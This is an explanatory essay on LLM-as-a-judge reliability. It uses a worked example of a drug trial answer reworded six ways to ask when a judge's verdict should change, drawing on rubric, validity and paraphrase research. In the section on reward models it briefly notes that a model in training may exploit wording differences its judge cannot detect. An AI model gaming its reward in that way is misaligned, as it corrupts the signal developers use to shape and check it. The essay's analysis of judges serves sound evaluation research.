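# When a Judge's Verdict Should Change If the Same Answer Is Reworded

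## Judges, verdicts and rewordings

A judge is a person or a model that grades a written answer or picks the better of two. Examiners are judges, and increasingly so are language models. Human graders judge well, but they are expensive and hard to supply in large numbers, as Dev, Sloan and colleagues note in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), so other AI systems now do much of the grading of AI systems. The judge's grade or choice is its verdict. The criterion is the property that the verdict should measure, such as factual correctness.

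A rewording is any change to an answer's words that someone presents as leaving the answer the same. Judges often change their verdicts when an answer is reworded. Some of these changes are errors. Others are correct because the new wording states or suggests something the old wording did not, and a judge that kept its old verdict would be wrong. Calling two texts "the same answer in other words" doesn't settle whether the verdict should change, because whether they are the same answer is the point in doubt.

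### How a model judge works

A model judge is an ordinary language model with a particular job. It receives a question, an answer and a rubric, the written instructions that tell it what the criterion is and how to score it. Correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction-following are typical criteria, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). The model writes a reply, often a few sentences of reasoning and then a grade, and a short program picks the grade out of the reply. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing judges, write the arrangement as

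z = κ(M(P, R, x, y))

where M is the model with its settings, P the prompt that tells it how to carry out the grading, R the rubric, x the question, y the answer, κ the program that processes the reply, and z the verdict. A change in any of these parts can change z. Only y is the answer.

The verdict may be a label such as pass or fail, a score on a scale, or a preference for one of two answers. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", giving its reasoning before the number. Because one number covers all three properties, a drop after a rewording doesn't show which property the judge rated lower. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), preferences matter most for collecting the human or machine choices used in later training, while scores suit work that needs an absolute standard, such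 as feedback to students.

With longer rubrics, the judge scores each item separately, and the total is a weighted sum of those scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes this as r = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score on item cₖ and wₖ is that item's weight. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, against 41,180 rubric items from HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The model received each item in a separate request. About 29,000 of the items described content that an answer should contain, and the rest described content it should avoid.

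The same researchers compared the grader with physicians on a sample of other medical answers. Its macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.707. That nearly matches the 0.709 reported by HealthBench's developers, but it leaves room for considerable disagreement with doctors. Test designers also expect the form of an answer to sway such graders. For example, *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses a companion set of 525 clinicians' queries, reports scores adjusted for length.

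### Reward models and guard models

Two relatives of the model judge return verdicts that hardly anyone reads one by one.

A reward model helps train another model by scoring its answers. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. *reWordBench* (2025) gives a standard recipe for building one, which is to collect prompts, responses and scores, then train the reward model to closely match the recorded scores. The other model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the other model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

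A general-purpose judge with a rubric can also do this job. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using rubric scores from Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the reward. Judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined.

A judge's mistakes have greater consequences in training than in a table of test results. A model in training may exploit any difference its judge cannot detect, as Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026). If a reward model gives "may reduce" and "reduces" the same score, the reward gives the model no incentive to keep the "may".

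A guard model labels text as safe or unsafe. The prompt template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) contains the forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The first line of the reply must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line names the categories. Meta's Llama Guard and NVIDIA's NemotronGuard label both users' prompts and models' responses, according to *TRACE* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says its developers use Qwen3Guard both to intervene while a model is still writing and as a training signal, so the roles of guard and reward model can overlap.

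A safety label can decide what response a user gets. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that when Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, the prompt never reached that model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, while developers using the API got a refusal. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models also change their labels when text is paraphrased.

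### Six wordings of one answer

Suppose a patient asks a model whether a new drug prevents strokes, and the model has the results of a trial in which 1,000 patients took the drug and another 1,000 took a placebo. The model could answer in any of these ways.

| | Wording | Change from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The drug may reduce strokes: 20 of 1,000 treated patients had one, against 30 of 1,000 on placebo." | |
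| B | "On placebo, 30 of 1,000 patients suffered a stroke, against 20 of 1,000 given the medicine: the medicine may lower the number of strokes." | Synonyms and a new order |
| C | "The drug reduces strokes: 20 of 1,000 treated patients had one, against 30 of 1,000 on placebo." | "May reduce" becomes "reduces" |
| D | "The drug may reduce strokes: 980 of 1,000 treated patients stayed free of stroke, against 970 of 1,000 on placebo." | Counts the patients without a stroke |
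| E | "The drug may cut strokes by a third." | One relative figure and no others |
| F | "The drug may reduce strokes: 20 of 1,000 treated patients had one, against 30 of 1,000 on placebo, as any competent doctor will confirm." | Six words added at the end |

A judge has given A 8 out of 10. Which of B to F deserve a different grade?

The amount of altered text is a poor guide to whether the verdict should change. B rearranges the whole sentence, while C changes two words. Chen and colleagues say of edits in general that rewriting a paragraph can leave the correct verdict unchanged, while changing two words can overturn it. Checking the arithmetic isn't enough either. D follows from A by subtraction. E is accurate too, since 20 is a third less than 30, but a fall from 3 strokes to 2 would also be a cut of a third. F repeats every word of A. Two careful people could disagree about several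 of these, and both might be right if they were using different criteria, so the question stays open until somebody states what the grade should measure.

### Two ways to be wrong

Two wordings are equivalent for a criterion if they do not differ in anything the criterion covers. A judge is over-sensitive if it changes its verdict between equivalent wordings, and over-invariant if it keeps its verdict when the criterion requires a new one. For example, a judge that gives wording A an 8 is over-sensitive if it gives an equivalent wording B a 5, and over-invariant if it gives wording C an 8 when C deserves less than A.

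Chen and colleagues express this as two numbers. Here, J(x) is the verdict on an answer x, and Tx is that answer after an edit T.

S is the probability that J(x) = J(Tx), over edits that leave the correct verdict alone.

R is the probability that J(x) ≠ J(Tx), over edits that change the correct verdict.

Over-sensitivity pulls S below 1, and over-invariance pulls R below 1. Neither number limits the other. For example, a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 gives 7 to A, to each of the five rewordings, to "the drug doubles the number of strokes", and to an unrelated soup recipe. Its verdict never changes, so S is 1, a perfect mark for consistency, and R is 0. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging S and R doesn't help, because both of these useless judges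 get 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. The judges averaged 0.945 on S and only 0.319 on R. Chen and colleagues believed that nobody had measured R for judges before, which goes too far. Hassell and colleagues describe FBI, a 2024 benchmark in which Doddapaneni and colleagues planted known defects in answers to see whether judges caught them. Dev and colleagues also use two kinds of test. They paraphrase an answer and expect the same grade, and they rewrite it so that it plainly breaks the rubric and expect a different grade.

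R gives credit for any change in the verdict, so a judge that raised the grade of a worsened answer would score well. Hassell and colleagues avoid this by requiring the verdict to move in the right direction, but anyone using their method must decide how large the move has to be. In one demonstration on a ten-point scale, a one-point change counted as no change, but any fall counted as a proper response to a worse answer. A judge that took one point off every altered answer, good or bad, would have passed both tests.

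Examiners have older terms for much of this. Reliability means getting the same result again, and validity means measuring what one set out to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), whose organisation, No More Marking, had introduced AI judges a year earlier, give the example of a ten-word spelling test in *The black box of AI assessment*. Different markers would agree on the score, but it would show little about how well a pupil writes.

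Some judges lean towards giving every answer the same score, though no serious judge goes that far. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* covers a trial in which Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 marked psychology exam essays from three UK universities. When they re-marked 100 essays over five days, the models gave identical marks 99%, 98% and 84% of the time, respectively. Their marks also bunched in the middle. On average, every model marked essays that human examiners put at 75 several points lower, and essays at 50 several points higher. The models' combined mark fell in the same degree band as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

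OpRaise acknowledges that human marks are an imperfect standard. Part of this pattern would appear with any second marker, since an unusually high mark usually owes something to luck. Luck alone does not explain as well why the models' marks had such a narrow range. On a measure where 1 means the full spread of the human marks, the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. They also gave somewhat higher marks to longer essays and to essays with a wider vocabulary, although these features barely predicted the human marks. So a judge can fail to separate the best essays from the middling ones and still respond to length.

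### Rewording the answer and rewording the instructions

Many studies of "prompt sensitivity" in judges reword something other than the answer being judged. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) keeps the judged text identical, byte for byte, and varies the instruction. One version asks whether a statement is "factually correct", another whether it is "accurate", and both ask for a yes or a no. If the two instructions mean the same thing, the correct verdict is the same under both, and any disagreement beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency is an error. As the paper states, its measure covers only stability. A judge that is wrong about every statement, in the same way under both instructions, gets a perfect 1.0.

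People also disagree about which changes to a judge's instructions should leave its verdict the same. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and swapped synonyms as noise that a good judge should ignore, but treats a rubric with reordered items as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. Hassell and colleagues include reordering among the changes that should make no difference, and they found a conversation whose average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 out of 10 after it. The conversation itself had not changed, so the drop is a problem for that judge on either view.

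Rewording the answer offers no such guarantee, because it changes the thing being judged. If the verdict differs between A and C, the judge may have responded to a trivial difference or to a real one, and the verdicts alone are not enough to tell which. Results from one kind of test also do not carry over to the other, since a judge may be unaffected by a rephrased instruction and still grade F higher for its confidence. Hassell and colleagues therefore report changes to the prompt, the rubric, the question and the answer separately. For changes to the answer, someone also has to decide, before looking at any verdict, whether the grade should change.

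## State what the verdict is supposed to measure

A verdict should change if and only if the rewording either changes something the criterion counts or gives good evidence about it. If the criterion is factual correctness, changing "1918" to "1919" should affect the verdict, but moving a comma should not. Harder cases require stating both the rule and the criterion more exactly.

### The rule in symbols

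As before, J(x) is the verdict on an answer x, and Tx is the reworded answer. We ignore any variation in J from one run to the next. The grade that x deserves under the criterion C, on the judge's own scale, is g(x, C). This grade takes into account everything else the judge may properly use, such as the question, a reference answer and background knowledge. A good judge meets two conditions.

1. If g(Tx, C) = g(x, C), then J(Tx) = J(x).
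2. If g(Tx, C) > g(x, C), then J(Tx) > J(x), and if g(Tx, C) < g(x, C), then J(Tx) < J(x).

An over-sensitive judge breaks condition 1, and an over-invariant judge breaks condition 2. If the judge chooses between two answers, both conditions apply to which answer deserves to win. Condition 2 specifies the direction of the change, which the R of Chen and colleagues does not.

Both conditions concern only changes in the verdict, so a judge that gives every answer two points too many can still meet them. Whether a rewording changes the verdict also depends on the scale. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" might lower an answer's score by one point out of ten without turning a pass into a fail.

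Because C appears in every term, no edit is harmless for every C. Chen and colleagues give the example of changing a text's register, such as making casual prose formal. This changes the correct verdict if the criterion is tone, but not if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence.

Whether two answers mean the same thing doesn't determine whether they should get the same verdict. If a question asks in which year the First World War ended, "in November 1918" says more than "in 1918", yet both deserve full marks for correctness. "Take one tablet every twelve hours, with food" gives the same instructions as "One tablet, with food, is the dose, the interval between doses being twelve hours", but a judge of clarity should prefer the first. "Meaning" is also imprecise here, since a sentence can imply or presuppose things that it does not state.

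### When a description counts as evidence

The rule mentions evidence because judges often cannot observe the property they grade. A teacher grading understanding, for example, sees only what the student wrote. But almost any wording could suggest something about almost any property, so the rule must limit what counts as evidence.

Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, works out such a limit for rational choice in general. The principle in her title is that a rational person does not evaluate the same thing differently just because it is described differently. It holds without exception only for people who know everything. A history student who doesn't realise that Cicero and Tully are the same man may admire Cicero's speeches and think little of Tully's without being incoherent.

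But ignorance alone doesn't justify a different verdict, as Fisher shows with an example. A customer tries on several dresses, and a personal shopper then asks her how each one fits. The last dress is yellow and made by Givenchy. The customer knows the brand is prestigious but doesn't know it made this dress. The shopper can ask about "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". If she would rate the fit higher on hearing "Givenchy", nothing justifies the difference, because she learns nothing more about the fit from the name. Fisher attributes the difference to snobbery.

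In its final form, her principle requires the same evaluation under both descriptions unless one of two sets of conditions holds:

- (a) the person does not know that the descriptions, as she interprets them in that context, share an object; (b) she therefore believes that they may refer to different objects with different properties; and (c) those properties would justify different evaluations; or
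- (d) she does not know that the object's context is the same under both descriptions; (e) she believes that the contexts may differ; and (f) those differences would justify different evaluations.

The student meets conditions (a) to (c), but the customer fails (c) because a prestigious maker is no reason to rate the fit higher. Conditions (d) to (f) cover hints about the context. For example, "he made 40% of his shots" suggests that 40% is good for such a player.

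It matters that the customer has tried on the dress because, as Fisher points out, that overrides anything the brand might have suggested about fit. Someone ordering by post could reasonably give the brand a little weight. The same goes for wording F of the stroke answer, which ends "as any competent doctor will confirm". A judge who knows nothing about the drug might give some weight to a report that doctors agree, but a judge who has the trial results should ignore it.

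Fisher's principle needs adjusting before it applies to judges. She takes people's beliefs as they are, so the student's ranking is rational even though it rests on a mistake. An examiner with the same mistaken belief would still give the wrong grade, so a verdict needs good evidence, not just sincere belief. Her principle also requires the description to be separate from the object it describes. When a judge grades the quality of writing, the wording is the object, so rewording an answer changes what is being graded.

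### Irrelevant variance in exams

Educational testers call the customer's error construct-irrelevant variance. A construct is what a test is meant to measure, so it corresponds to the criterion. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two threats to a test. It may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad, so that scores also reflect something else. For example, difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge makes weak readers' scores too low, and a question whose format gives away the answer makes scores too high.

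A judge of reworded answers can fail in the same ways. Its measure is too narrow if it overlooks "may" when grading certainty, and too broad if it rewards F for mentioning doctors. Messick describes the irrelevant variance as reliable, so a judge can give the same grade twice and still be measuring something irrelevant.

The definition of the construct determines what counts as an error. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, a chapter of the 2014 standards that the American Educational Research Association publishes with other bodies, treats any variation in a person's scores that does not fit that definition as measurement error. But Messick calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". He gives the example of skill in communicating mathematics, which may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct in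 the standards of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics. An examiner who takes marks off a correct but garbled proof may therefore be wrong if the exam measures mathematical knowledge, but right if it measures mathematical power.

In practice, the rubric has to define what the verdict measures. According to Eckes, who studies the errors of human raters, good ratings fully represent the construct as the rubric defines it. If the rubric defines the wrong construct, even a careful judge will therefore be misled. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* describes such a case, found in a 2026 re-scoring of a study of AI agents working in teams. The study was meant to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but its judge counted any incompatible statement, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the failure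 when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. The mismatch was also related to the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

Whether a verdict should change after a rewording depends on what it is supposed to measure. Suppose an agent's answer changes from "the total is 12" to "my teammate wrongly put the total at 12". The verdict should change if the judge is checking whether the agent asserted something false, but it need not change if the judge is checking for any mention of the wrong total.

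### Six wordings under four criteria

To apply the rule to the stroke answer, we assume the judge has no evidence about the drug beyond the trial results. That evidence is rather weak. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least as large as 20 against 30 strokes, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time, so "may reduce" is a fair description. The table gives the grade each wording deserves compared with A.

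| Wording | Factual correctness | Certainty that fits the evidence | Usefulness to a lay reader | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "may reduce", with counts of strokes | Starting point | Starting point | Starting point | Starting point |
| B: synonyms, new order | Same | Same | Same, or slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| C: "reduces" | Doubtful, probably lower | Lower | Lower | Same |
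| D: counts of patients without a stroke | Same | Same | Doubtful | Same, or slightly lower |
| E: "may cut strokes by a third" | Same | Doubtful | Lower | Doubtful, perhaps higher |
| F: "as any competent doctor will confirm" | Same or lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

**Factual correctness.** B and D contain the same facts as A. E contains fewer, but they are all accurate, and omitting a fact is not an error. If completeness also matters, it should be a separate criterion.

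C is doubtful because "correct" can mean true or supported. If the drug works, C is true. But this judge can't know whether it works, and "reduces" is a riskier claim than "may reduce", so a lower grade is the better verdict. If the judge had a reference answer establishing that the drug works, a lower grade would be wrong.

F adds a claim about doctors that is almost certainly false if taken literally, since many competent doctors will never have heard of the trial. A strict judge will lower the grade for this, but a judge told to check only the medical claims won't, and neither has a reason to raise it.

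The verdict should depend partly on whether each version's certainty fits the evidence. B and D keep both the "may" and the information in the counts. C drops the "may", and this trial doesn't justify doing so. F keeps the "may", so strictly speaking the doctors would be confirming only a possibility. But the phrase still presents the matter as settled among experts, which the trial doesn't support.

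E is the hardest cell in the table. It keeps A's hedge but removes the counts that show how few strokes lie behind the estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from a 62% cut in strokes to a 17% rise, so "a third" on its own looks more precise than it is. The grade should fall if the criterion covers precision, but not if it covers only how likely the drug is to work.

**Usefulness to a lay reader.** B is slightly less useful because it puts its conclusion last, though some patients may find "medicine" friendlier than "drug". C is blunt and so easier to act on, but its claim is firmer than the evidence allows, and the patient would be acting on a misunderstanding. E hides the size of the benefit, which in this trial was one stroke fewer per hundred patients. F claims an expert consensus that nobody has demonstrated.

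D could reasonably be judged either way. A patient who asked about strokes has to subtract to find out how many people had one, but she learns at once that 97 in 100 patients avoided a stroke even on placebo, which may be what she most needs to know. The rubric's author has to decide which kind of help counts.

**Quality of writing.** B is clumsy because it repeats "the medicine" on both sides of a colon. C reads as well as A. D begins with strokes and then counts people who didn't have one, which is slightly jarring and might lower its grade a little. E is short and clean, so a judge who values concision will raise its grade, but one who thinks good medical writing shows its evidence will not. F ends with an unnecessary clause.

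Only D could keep A's grade under all four criteria, and even that depends on how the rubric settles a disputed cell.

### "Overall quality"

Suppose instead that the rubric is for "overall quality", and the judge gives A an 8 and E a 7. Say E is one point worse than A on usefulness, one point better on writing, and equal on the rest. E's quality minus A's is then the weight on writing minus the weight on usefulness. The rubric gives neither weight, so we can't tell whether E's lower grade is right.

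*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test. Let d be the list of differences between two answers, one for each criterion, and W the set of weightings w that the rubric allows. The test calculates the smallest and largest values of w · d over W. The rubric supports a winner only if both values fall on the same side of zero.

In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single way in at most twelve words. If each of the first answer's two merits has a weight of 0.35 and each of the second's has a weight of 0.15, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result.

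A vague rubric still rules out some verdicts. F is no better than A on any of the four criteria and worse on several, so A scores higher under any weighting that gives every criterion some weight. If "overall quality" means a weighted mix of this kind, a judge that prefers F to A has made an error, and the same holds for C.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether judges can tell a conflict from a clear win. They told six open-weight models exactly how two answers compared on each of five criteria, and instructed them to name no winner when the criteria conflicted, and not to use majority voting. All six models were perfect on 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and 289 equal pairs. But on the 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In total, 577 of these choices stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and all 577 favored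 the answer that won more criteria, as majority voting would.

Models that reasoned before answering made the error in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But a model can't recover weights by reasoning if nobody chose them. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged the answers themselves, with no trade-off specified, it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) emphasises that more than one grade can be correct when the item or the criterion is ambiguous. If 7 and 8 are both defensible for an answer, a change from one to the other after rewording doesn't prove an error. The two versions aren't necessarily equally good either, since a person can lack a settled preference between two things without thinking them equal.

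### Do judges keep to one criterion?

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, suspected that model judges given a vague rubric do not choose one weighting of the criteria and keep to it. They use the term "situational preference" for a judge applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Their standard prompt left plenty of room for this, because it asked which of two responses was better and listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail without giving them weights.

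Their test, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the differences are finer. Thirteen judges compared all 15 pairs for each question in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. Feng and colleagues calculated two scores, both better when lower:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree.
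- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

| | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best overall) | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.091 | 4.079 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.158 | 6.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.410 | 8.869 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.239 | 6.523 |

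The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different students saw the two orders of each pair, so their scores mix disagreement between students with any inconsistency in one student's judgments. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

To test their explanation, Feng and colleagues had the judge write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair. On the hard version, this cut IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. They conclude that shifting criteria cause much of the inconsistency.

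The improvement is real, but its explanation is less certain. IPI compares two verdicts on the same pair, so a judge that changed criteria only between pairs would score a perfect 0. TOV seems to measure shifting criteria better, but every pair with conflicting verdicts also adds at least 1 to it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, those conflicts account for at least 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 of its 4.079 TOV. Most of what Sage detected was therefore sensitivity to order, and most of that remained after the judge had a fixed rubric. Sage also never rewords an answer, so its results don't show how much a rubric would reduce mistaken reactions to wording.

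A rubric that the judge writes for itself may also be consistent but wrong. The person who needs the grade should choose the criterion, and can often do so in a few lines. For the stroke answer, the rubric could be: "Grade only whether the certainty expressed fits the trial. Count hedges, claims of expert agreement and the precision of the figures. Ignore style, length and order." Under this rubric, B and D must keep A's grade, while C, E and F must lose marks. E is no longer in doubt because the rubric mentions precision.

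People may still disagree about how well an answer does on a criterion. Pan and colleagues examined this with MultiPref, a collection of human ratings, using a fixed rule that picks an answer only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the average scores of other raters. The gap was similar when they used one other rater's scores instead of an average.

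## Find which part of the meaning the rewording changes

A rubric specifies which properties of an answer count. Applying it to a reworded answer requires knowing which properties changed. Calling the rewording a paraphrase doesn't help much, because people use that word for several relations between texts.

### Competing definitions of paraphrase

The strictest definition of paraphrase requires two sentences to have the same truth conditions. Philosophers often represent a sentence's truth conditions as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If W(x) is that set for sentence x, then x and y are paraphrases when W(x) = W(y). "Google bought YouTube" and "Google acquired YouTube" meet this standard, or come very close.

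Other researchers ask for entailment in both directions. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so in logic this is the same requirement. In language technology it is looser. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, describes it as whether a reader could infer each text from the other in context, and readers use a good deal of background knowledge to make those inferences.

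In *Reluctant Paraphrase*, Dras counts two sentences as paraphrases if either one entails the other. So "There was a girl in the corner" is a paraphrase of "There was a girl standing in the corner", even though only the shorter sentence would be true if the girl were sitting. Dras was designing a system to trim finished texts to a length limit, and trimming usually loses some meaning.

The loosest definitions accept approximate sameness. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) call wordings "quasi-paraphrases" if they convey roughly the same meaning, deliberately ignoring differences in connotation, the speaker's attitude and modality (words like "may" and "must"). If a school says its buses "seat" 40 students each, "cram in 40" and "might accommodate 40" are both quasi-paraphrases. By this definition, wording C of the stroke answer, which changes "may reduce" to "reduces", would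 be a paraphrase of A. It would also meet Dras's definition, because whatever reduces strokes also may reduce them.

Linguists have not settled on any of these definitions of paraphrase. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) still found none that was universally accepted, more than a decade after Bhagat and Hovy. One reason is that very few rewordings meet the strict definition. Bhagat and Hovy cite the linguist Clark, who held that any two forms contrast in meaning. If Clark is right, every rewording changes some of the meaning.

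Whether two wordings mean the same thing can depend on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, notes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are often interchangeable, since listeners can work out which animal the speaker means. But the same substitution can change the meaning of a statement about preferences, since someone who dislikes chihuahuas may be fond of dogs in general.

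People also loosen the definition of paraphrase to suit different tasks. Gohsen and colleagues identified 25 tasks that researchers treat as paraphrasing. A copy editor has to preserve the meaning exactly. Someone adapting a text for European readers may turn a pound of rice at about a dollar into half a kilo at about €1.50, which changes the quantity and the price. "Positive reframing" turns a complaint about a bland dish into a remark that the speaker has made tastier ones. Gohsen and colleagues warn that results from different paraphrase collections are not comparable unless the collections' makers state which kind of paraphrase they collected.

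Bhagat and Hovy similarly conclude that whether a paraphrase is useful probably depends on the application. For grading, asking what differs between two answers is therefore more useful than asking whether they are paraphrases.

### Which operations keep the sense

Bhagat and Hovy list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases. They applied 24 of them to ten newspaper sentences each and asked two annotators whether each result was a paraphrase. For the remaining operation, which relies on knowledge of the world, they took ten existing pairs. The table shows some of the operations, with examples that the annotators did not necessarily see.

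| Operation | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a repeated phrase | "Chris can run fast, too" → "Chris can, too" | 100% |
| Synonym | "bought" → "acquired" | 95% |
| Approximate number | "at least 23" soldiers → "about 25" | 95% |
| Active to passive | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | 85% |
| Change of modality | "must buy" → "bought" | 80% |
| Likely future effect | "is in talks to buy" → "bought" | 70% |
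| Person for device | "The pilot took off" → "The plane took off" | 30% |

Each figure rests on 20 judgments, from two annotators and ten sentences. Changing the modality can turn a planned purchase into a completed one, yet its figure differs by only one judgment from the figure for switching between active and passive, which Bhagat and Hovy consider one of the safest operations. High acceptance shows that two people found the sentences close enough for a general purpose, but not that a judge assessing certainty could ignore the difference.

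In *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level*, Kovatchev (2022) asks the more useful question of whether a type of rewording keeps the meaning. His typology extends one by Vila and colleagues, which sorts paraphrases by the linguistic level of the change, such as word forms, vocabulary, syntax or discourse. He marks 14 of the 27 entries in his typology as keeping the meaning, 11 as sometimes keeping it, and two, "entailment" and "non-paraphrase", as not keeping it.

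The 14 include changes in spelling, punctuation and order, and replacing a word with a habitual synonym, such as "magistrate" with "judge". The 11 include added or deleted material, switched negation, and substitutions that work only in context. A news story can replace a ship's "cargo" with "explosives" if the cargo was explosives. But replacing "He beat testicular cancer" with "He battled testicular cancer" is the same kind of substitution, and only the first means that the patient recovered. Switching between singular and plural can also change the meaning. If "the boat" means one particular vessel, "You can't get to Mallorca with the boat" is a much weaker claim than "Boats can't get to Mallorca".

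Kovatchev marks changes of modal verb as keeping the sense. That is reasonable for "might" and "may", but a reader who applied it to the "may" missing from C would approve the change that a judge of certainty should catch. The typology of Zhou and colleagues goes further and includes "bought" and "intends to buy" as an example of one of its types. These lists are good for finding where two texts differ, but they don't show that the difference is harmless.

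### The layers of meaning

Linguists distinguish several layers of meaning, and a rewording can change one without changing the others. The layers are easier to see in pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect.

Truth conditions change between "20 patients had a stroke" and "25 patients had a stroke". Most fact-checking concerns this layer.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "The patient has stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke, but "The patient does not smoke" is also true of someone who never did. The usual way to detect a presupposition is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "The patient hasn't stopped smoking" and "Has the patient stopped smoking?" both still assume a past habit. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, shows the same pattern with "Federico regrets missing the shot", which still assumes that he missed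 when it is negated, turned into a question or qualified with "maybe". A judge who checks only what an answer asserts can overlook a false presupposition.

"The drug is cheap and effective" and "The drug is cheap but effective" are true in the same circumstances. "But" adds a contrast, suggesting that cheap drugs usually don't work. The philosopher Paul Grice called this a conventional implicature, an implication that is part of a word's meaning but doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. The linguist Christopher Potts later applied the term to asides, including clauses that begin with "as". Wording F ends with such an aside, "as any competent doctor will confirm". If a listener replied "That's not true", most people would take her to be denying that the drug may reduce strokes, and the claim about doctors would go unchallenged.

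Listeners infer conversational implicatures by reasoning about why a speaker said one thing and not another. "Some patients improved" usually suggests that not all of them did, because a speaker who knew that all had improved would normally say so. "Some but not all patients improved" makes this explicit. Fisher cites Grice's example of a reviewer who writes that a singer produced sounds corresponding closely to the score of a song. Because the reviewer could have written "sang", readers conclude the performance was dreadful.

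"May reduce" and "reduces" express different degrees of certainty. This layer of meaning overlaps with truth conditions, since "may reduce" can still be true of a drug that doesn't work, while "reduces" is false. It needs separate attention because people often treat hedges as padding when they reword a text.

Rewording can change a sentence's emphasis without changing the facts. "The drug caused the rash" could answer "What happened?" or "What caused the rash?" "It was the drug that caused the rash" fits only the second question, because it is worded for someone who already knows about the rash. Dras suggests measuring such changes roughly by counting how many questions each version could answer. This matters to a judge of relevance because an answer may contain the right fact and still read as a reply to a different question.

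Finally, rewording can change tone, which the logician Gottlob Frege called colouring. "Slim" and "skinny" can describe the same body, but only "slim" is a compliment. Fisher discusses examples from the philosopher Stefano Predelli, including "hurray" and "alas", which show the speaker's attitude to a fact, and "navel" and "belly button", which suggest whether the listener is an adult or a child.

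### Four tests to run in order

1. **Entailment each way.** Try to imagine a situation in which the original is true and the rewording false. Then try the reverse. If neither is possible, the truth conditions are the same.
2. **Cancellation.** Take whatever the rewording seems to imply and add a denial of it. If the result makes sense, the implication was conversational. If the result is contradictory or very odd, the implication belongs to the meaning of the words.
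3. **A change of words.** Express the same content differently. An implication that survives came from the content, and one that disappears came from the particular words.
4. **Substitution.** Put both versions into the same larger sentence, such as "It's good that ...", and see whether the two results still agree.

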